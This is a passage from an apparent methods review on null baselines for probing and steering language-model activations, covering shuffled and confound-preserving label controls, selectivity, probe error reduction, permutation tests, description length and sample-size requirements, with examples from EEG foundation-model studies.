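The vector produced the full recovery when added only at the final label and none when added only during the written reasoning, which is better evidence for the label explanation. Adding a constant to the two labels' logits had the same effect on accuracy as the vector. The results for different strengths are less clear. One table lists perfect accuracy on the whole dataset when the vector is added to every problem at strengths between 0.25 and 1, but according to the text, no strength restored contradictions without damaging entailment.

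A vector computed from shuffled success and failure labels also achieved 100% on contradictions, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. As with the extreme null scores described earlier, this is probably because a random split rarely balances the dominant difference exactly, so the shuffled vector tilts towards it. Scaling the vector to a fixed length then hides how small the imbalance was. The sign of the tilt is random, so about half of shuffles should push towards "entailment" and repair nothing. A researcher who tested only one of those shuffles would see a large gap between the real and shuffled vectors, although both act on the output label.

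### Shuffling the concept but keeping the confound

A researcher who suspects a confound can shuffle labels only among examples that match on it. Suppose that 160 of the 200 ambitious training sentences mention money, compared with 40 of the other 200. The researcher shuffles labels among the 200 sentences that mention money, and separately among the 200 that don't. The first group still has 160 positive labels and the second still has 40. The new labels are as strongly related to money as the real ones are, but within each group they are unrelated to ambition.

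If the probe can easily detect whether a sentence mentions money, its null scores now centre on about 80%. A score of 85% on the real labels would then be 35 points above a full shuffle but only 5 above the restricted one. On 100 test sentences, the standard deviation of a score around 80% is 4 points, so the researcher would need more test data to be confident that the direction captures anything besides money.

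Random-split pairs are a partial version of this control because they keep whatever the two members of a pair share. Suppose a researcher pairs a right answer with a wrong one for each of many medical questions. The topic doesn't predict the label, but if right answers tend to be longer, a probe could use length instead. Swapping the labels within pairs would not reveal this.

*Learning to Read Out* applied a restricted shuffle to word categories in Pythia-160M, swapping labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length, vector norm and type (such as lowercase words or digits). A second control replaced each category with random tokens that matched it on these properties, and a third predicted the category from the properties alone. When no matching token was available, the second control relaxed the match. Missing matches are a common problem because the number of groups grows quickly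 as properties are added. Six properties with two levels each make 64 groups, so 400 examples would average about six per group.

The restricted shuffle also fails if the confound matches the label perfectly. If all the ambitious sentences mention money and none of the others do, every group contains a single label and shuffling changes nothing, so the researcher needs new sentences. A full shuffle is always possible, which is why *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) makes it the default control. That study trains a model on another model's choices between pairs of words. Its stricter control changes half of the choices but keeps the number of times each word is chosen the same, so word frequency can't explain any improvement.

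Researchers can also remove a confound when they write the examples. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used pairs of sentences with the same morally loaded verb, so that only the context determined whether the action was right or wrong. Its probe scored 0.20 to 0.28 above a baseline that used only the words, and reached 0.85 on sentence constructions left out of training. The study concludes that no probe relying on a single surface feature could do this, which is a little too strong because a surface cue shared by several constructions would also carry over.

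Estimating a confound's effect and subtracting it is difficult because the estimate can be noisy. Braun tried this in a test for contamination, correcting for surface differences between the texts. When he recomputed the correction with different random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test's null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value of his only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

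Braun therefore recommends choosing the texts so that a reader could not guess which ones the model had seen. The only exact method is to assign texts to the training data at random. An approximate method is to commission new texts that match the old ones, but most benchmarks have no such matched set. GSM8K, a set of maths problems, has one in GSM1k, which was matched on how often people solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

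This standard suits contamination because whether a model has seen a text is a fact about the model's training. Ambition and gratitude are properties of the text itself, so if readers couldn't tell the grateful texts from the others, the labels would be meaningless. A researcher studying these concepts can match texts only on particular features, and has to decide which features are confounds and which belong to the concept. For example, one grateful description in the emotion study ends "I'm so thankful to have such a good mother". Matching on vocabulary would remove "thankful" as a clue, even though it is excellent evidence of gratitude.

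## How wide the gap to real labels must be

There doesn't seem to be an accepted minimum for how far the real score must exceed the baseline. Hewitt and Liang compared probes by selectivity, the real score minus the control-task score, but didn't say how much was enough. Barez and colleagues explain what "high" and "low" selectivity mean but give no number for either. Wang and colleagues treat only a Concept Energy above zero as specific to the concept, so they require a positive gap but don't say how large it must be.

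Two works do set conditions, though neither is a threshold for selectivity. *What Would Falsify It?* requires a null direction to reproduce less than half of the real direction's effect, but this rule is for interventions. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested models pretrained on EEG, electrical recordings of brain activity. Zare credits a model's pretraining with a good diagnostic score only if the model meets four conditions:

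- it beats the best hand-designed features
- the interval for that margin excludes zero
- its pretraining data did not include the test patients or similar recordings
- it beats both randomized weights and shuffled labels

None of the tasks met all four. Zare drew up the conditions after the analysis and cautions that they are not an AUROC threshold.

### Why one number would not suit every task

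The largest possible selectivity depends on the number of classes. In *Refit the Probe*, control probes for the odd-or-even task scored about 50%, so no real probe could have a selectivity above 50 points. In another task, which tracked the six possible arrangements of three objects, control probes scored about 18%. A real probe on a transformer reached 93.8%, for a selectivity of 76 points. A minimum of 60 points would therefore accept this probe and reject an odd-or-even probe that was almost never wrong.

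A high control score also limits how large the gap can be. Hewitt and Liang's default MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity could be at most 7.2 points, and it was 4.5.

One remedy is to divide by the room available. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, defines probe error reduction as

PER = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

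with the control error averaged over ten permutations of the labels. The study used PER for regression and plain selectivity for predicting which countries share a border. If error means the share of wrong answers, the odd-or-even probe has a PER of at least 0.999 and the three-object probe 0.925, which puts them in the right order. Hewitt and Liang's default linear probe gets 0.90 and the MLP 0.63.

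PER can be the same for improvements that few people would call equally impressive. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the error, and so does going from 50% to 75%, so both give a PER of 0.5.

The choice of score matters too, because a threshold for one score can't be carried over to another. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared selectivity with the information gain that Pimentel and colleagues proposed. They showed that the two have very similar approximation errors if both use cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct label. But Hewitt and Liang used accuracy. For probes of English parts of speech, the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. For French and Spanish it was 0.06. The correlation between accuracy-based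 selectivity and information gain was also low, at 0.16 for English.

### Five criteria

| Criterion | What it measures | What moves it besides the concept | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in score | How many points the real labels gain over the baseline | Number of classes, ceiling, how easily activations identify words, any layer search that the baseline omits | Hewitt and Liang; Wang and colleagues; Mehrafarin and Konstas |
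| Permutation p-value | How often meaningless labels score as high | Size of the test set, number of shuffles, choice of unit to shuffle, any layer search that the shuffles omit | Jalal-Kamali; Zare |
| Standardized effect size | How many null standard deviations separate the real score from the null average | Size of the test set, and the layer search, which changes the null's average and spread | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
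| Ratio of null to real effect | What share of the result a meaningless baseline reproduces | Choice of zero point, noise when the real effect is small, size of the edit | *What Would Falsify It?* |
| Difference in description length | How many bits the real labels save compared with control labels | Number of examples and classes, choice of probe, cost of naming the layer | Voita and Titov |

### One result under each criterion

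Suppose a probe on the researcher's best layer classifies 72% of the 100 held-out examples correctly, and repeating the layer search on shuffled labels gives an average accuracy of 60%. The probe then beats chance (50%) by 22 points but the shuffled-label average by only 12. An accuracy of 72% on 100 examples has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the 95% interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 3 to 21 points.

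Neither gap exactly equals the direction's advantage on new data. If only one layer carries the concept, the search adds little to the real score, and the advantage is close to 0.22. If all 32 layers work equally well and make independent errors, a true accuracy of 0.62 at each layer is enough to produce a best score of 0.72, so the advantage is 0.12. The researcher can estimate the advantage directly by scoring the chosen layer on fresh examples.

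A probe on an uninformative layer classifies at least 72 of 100 examples correctly about six times in a million. The best of 32 independent layers does so about twice in 10,000. If the researcher runs 200 shuffles, probably none will reach 0.72, which would give a permutation p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

**Standardized effect size.** The best scores from independent uninformative layers have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so 0.72 is nearly five standard deviations above the null average. If these best scores were normally distributed, one that high would occur less than once in a million times. The correct figure is two in 10,000, because the distribution of the best of 32 scores has a longer upper tail.

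The effect size also grows with the size of the test set. With 400 test examples, the null average would fall to 0.55 and its standard deviation would halve. The same accuracy of 0.72 would then be about 14 standard deviations above the null, even though the direction would be no better.

**Ratio.** Using the intervention rule for accuracy is an adaptation, in which accuracy above chance takes the place of an effect. The share that the null reproduces is

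(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.72 − 0.50) ≈ 0.45

which is below the limit of 0.50. But the rule applies to the upper end of the 95% interval. The interval for the real accuracy is 0.63 to 0.81, so with the null average held at 0.60 the ratio could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.76. The direction fails.

If the researcher had changed only the size of the test set, to 200 examples, and found the same accuracy, the null average would be 0.57. The ratio would be 0.33, with an upper end of 0.46, and the direction would pass.

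The rule fits interventions better because a meaningless direction can change a model's output, and more data doesn't remove that effect. In this example, the null exceeds chance only because of the search over layers. On fresh examples it would average 0.50, and the ratio would be zero for any real score above chance.

The ratio makes more sense for control tasks, because the null score there reflects the probe's ability to memorize. The limit of 0.50 could still be too strict. Suppose chance is 13%, roughly what Li and colleagues got by always choosing the most common part of speech. Hewitt and Liang's most selective part-of-speech probe scored 97% on the real task and 64% on the control, which gives a ratio of 0.61. All nine part-of-speech probes in their main comparison would fail, including the ones they designed to be selective.

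**Description length.** Accuracy alone doesn't determine a code length, which depends on the probabilities the probe assigns. For a rough estimate, suppose the probe always gives its prediction a probability of 72% and is right that often. Each label then costs

−0.72 log₂ 0.72 − 0.28 log₂ 0.28 ≈ 0.86 bits

instead of 1, which saves about 14 bits over the 100 test labels. The sender also has to say which of the 32 layers to use, and that takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. About 9 bits remain. A code fixed in advance can shorten at most one labelling in 2⁹, or 512, by 9 bits, so luck is again an unlikely explanation. The bound is weaker than the permutation result, but it accounts for the layer search without any shuffling.

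### Significance and width

A wide gap can fail a significance test. In one analysis, Zare trained a probe to tell Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, using EEG recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's and 23 with frontotemporal dementia. The probe used activations from REVE, a pretrained EEG model with 69 million parameters, averaged over each person's recording.

With the real diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.670. When Zare shuffled the diagnoses among the participants 100 times, the AUROC averaged 0.517, with a standard deviation of 0.106. The gap of 15 points is wider than the 12 points in the running example, but nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high as the real labels, so the p-value was 0.099.

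The textbook formula for 36 and 23 independent test examples gives a standard deviation of only 0.078. That would put 0.670 more than two standard deviations above chance, and a researcher who relied on the formula would have called the result significant. But the scores on shuffled labels varied more than this, as they did in Jalal-Kamali's study.

With 59 participants, the test could easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that REVE fails to distinguish the diseases. The p-value also applies only to the participant-level analysis. Zare's main analysis scored four-second segments and had a higher AUROC of 0.767.

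In a large dataset, a narrow gap can be significant. Zare also tested REVE on detecting seizures, with 9,712 segments from 23 patients, and shuffled the labels within each patient. The actual gap was 29 points, but the scores on shuffled labels had a standard deviation of only 0.010, so a gap of three points would have been clearly significant.

### How many examples are enough

The researcher can work out in advance how large a test set has to be. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error on n independent examples is 0.5/√n. A gap g equals two standard errors when

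n = (2 × 0.5 / g)² = 1/g²

so resolving a gap of five points takes about 400 held-out examples. This is the point at which an observed gap just becomes clearly different from zero. If the true gap is five points, the observed gap will fall short about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researcher needs almost twice as many examples.

| Gap | Examples for two standard errors | Examples for an 80% chance of detection |
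|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | about 200 |
| 5 points | 400 | about 780 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | about 4,900 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | about 19,600 |

These figures assume that the researcher averages the null score over many shuffles, making its sampling error negligible. The score from a single shuffle is as noisy as the real score, so a five-point gap requires 800 examples instead of 400.

The number of examples needed also depends on the metric and the number of classes. A five-point gap needs about 530 examples for AUROC with balanced classes, but about 140 for accuracy with ten balanced classes, because chance scores vary less. As in a permutation test, these counts refer to exchangeable units, such as characters, rather than individual sentences.

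Since even a one-point gap becomes significant with enough examples, the necessary width depends on the claim.

### Matching the criterion to the claim

A permutation test that includes the layer search is the right criterion for the claim that a concept is **decodable** from the activations. Any gap that the test can distinguish from zero supports the claim, however narrow, and the gap in the running example meets this criterion.

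A researcher who wants to use the direction as a detector needs a gap wide enough for the application. Suppose one text in 100 expresses ambition, and the probe is right 72% of the time on both kinds of text. In 100 texts, it would flag the ambitious one 72% of the time and wrongly flag about 28 of the other 99, which is almost 40 false alarms for every correct detection.

A researcher who claims that a probe does more than memorize has to compare it with a control task whose units recur in the test set. The shuffles in the running example can't support this claim, however far below 0.72 they score.

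Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls for position in their study of written reasoning. The first was the control task described earlier, which gives each position one random label. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved the higher success rate at earlier positions. Against this second control, selectivity averaged 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

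The LLaMA probes had an average AUROC of 0.84, so the control must have averaged about 0.56, a little above chance. Position alone explains only a small part of the probes' success. Selectivity was also positive for all 50 probes, which is more convincing than a high average with some failures.

If a probe's accuracy is close to 100% on both the real task and the control task, selectivity is too small to show a difference between them. Description length is then the better measure, as in Voita and Titov's experiment on ELMo.

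Neither of these criteria can show that training added the information. Showing that requires running the same probe on a network with randomized weights and reporting an interval for the difference. BIOT, another of Zare's EEG models, distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.836. The shuffled labels averaged 0.503, and none of the 100 shuffles reached the real score. But a copy of BIOT with randomized weights scored 0.835, so training had no measurable benefit despite the 33-point gap over shuffled labels. On a Korean dataset with three diagnostic groups, the randomized version of REVE scored 0.667 and the trained version scored 0.570.

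The width of the gap over fully shuffled labels is irrelevant to the claim that a direction is specific to the concept. Zare trained probes to tell which of two datasets a recording came from. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five models, while shuffled labels averaged between 0.488 and 0.506, so the gap was about as wide as possible. The two datasets differed in equipment, processing and patients. If most of the dementia cases had come from one dataset, a dementia probe could have scored almost perfectly by using these differences.

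The ratio is a natural criterion here because it measures how much of the result a confound can reproduce. Suppose that shuffles which preserve the link between ambition and money average 0.68. The confound then reproduces 0.18/0.22, or 82%, of the accuracy above chance. The remaining four points are less than one standard error on 100 test examples. Even if the null average stayed at 0.68, the researcher would need about 500 test examples to distinguish the direction from one that tracks only money.

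An accuracy gap of any size cannot establish that the model uses the concept. In *What Would Falsify It?*, the option named by the expert's cue was about equally decodable in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the cue changed the answer in 29.7% of questions in the smaller model and 63.8% in the larger one.

The test of whether a model uses a concept compares the effect of an intervention with the effect of an equally large edit along a null direction. The ratio rule was designed for this comparison, but its only requirement for the absolute size of the real effect is an interval that excludes zero. The one result that passed had an effect about 0.05% as large as that of changing the cue itself. A researcher who claims that a concept matters to the model's behaviour should also set a minimum absolute effect before running the test, with a higher minimum for claims of greater influence.
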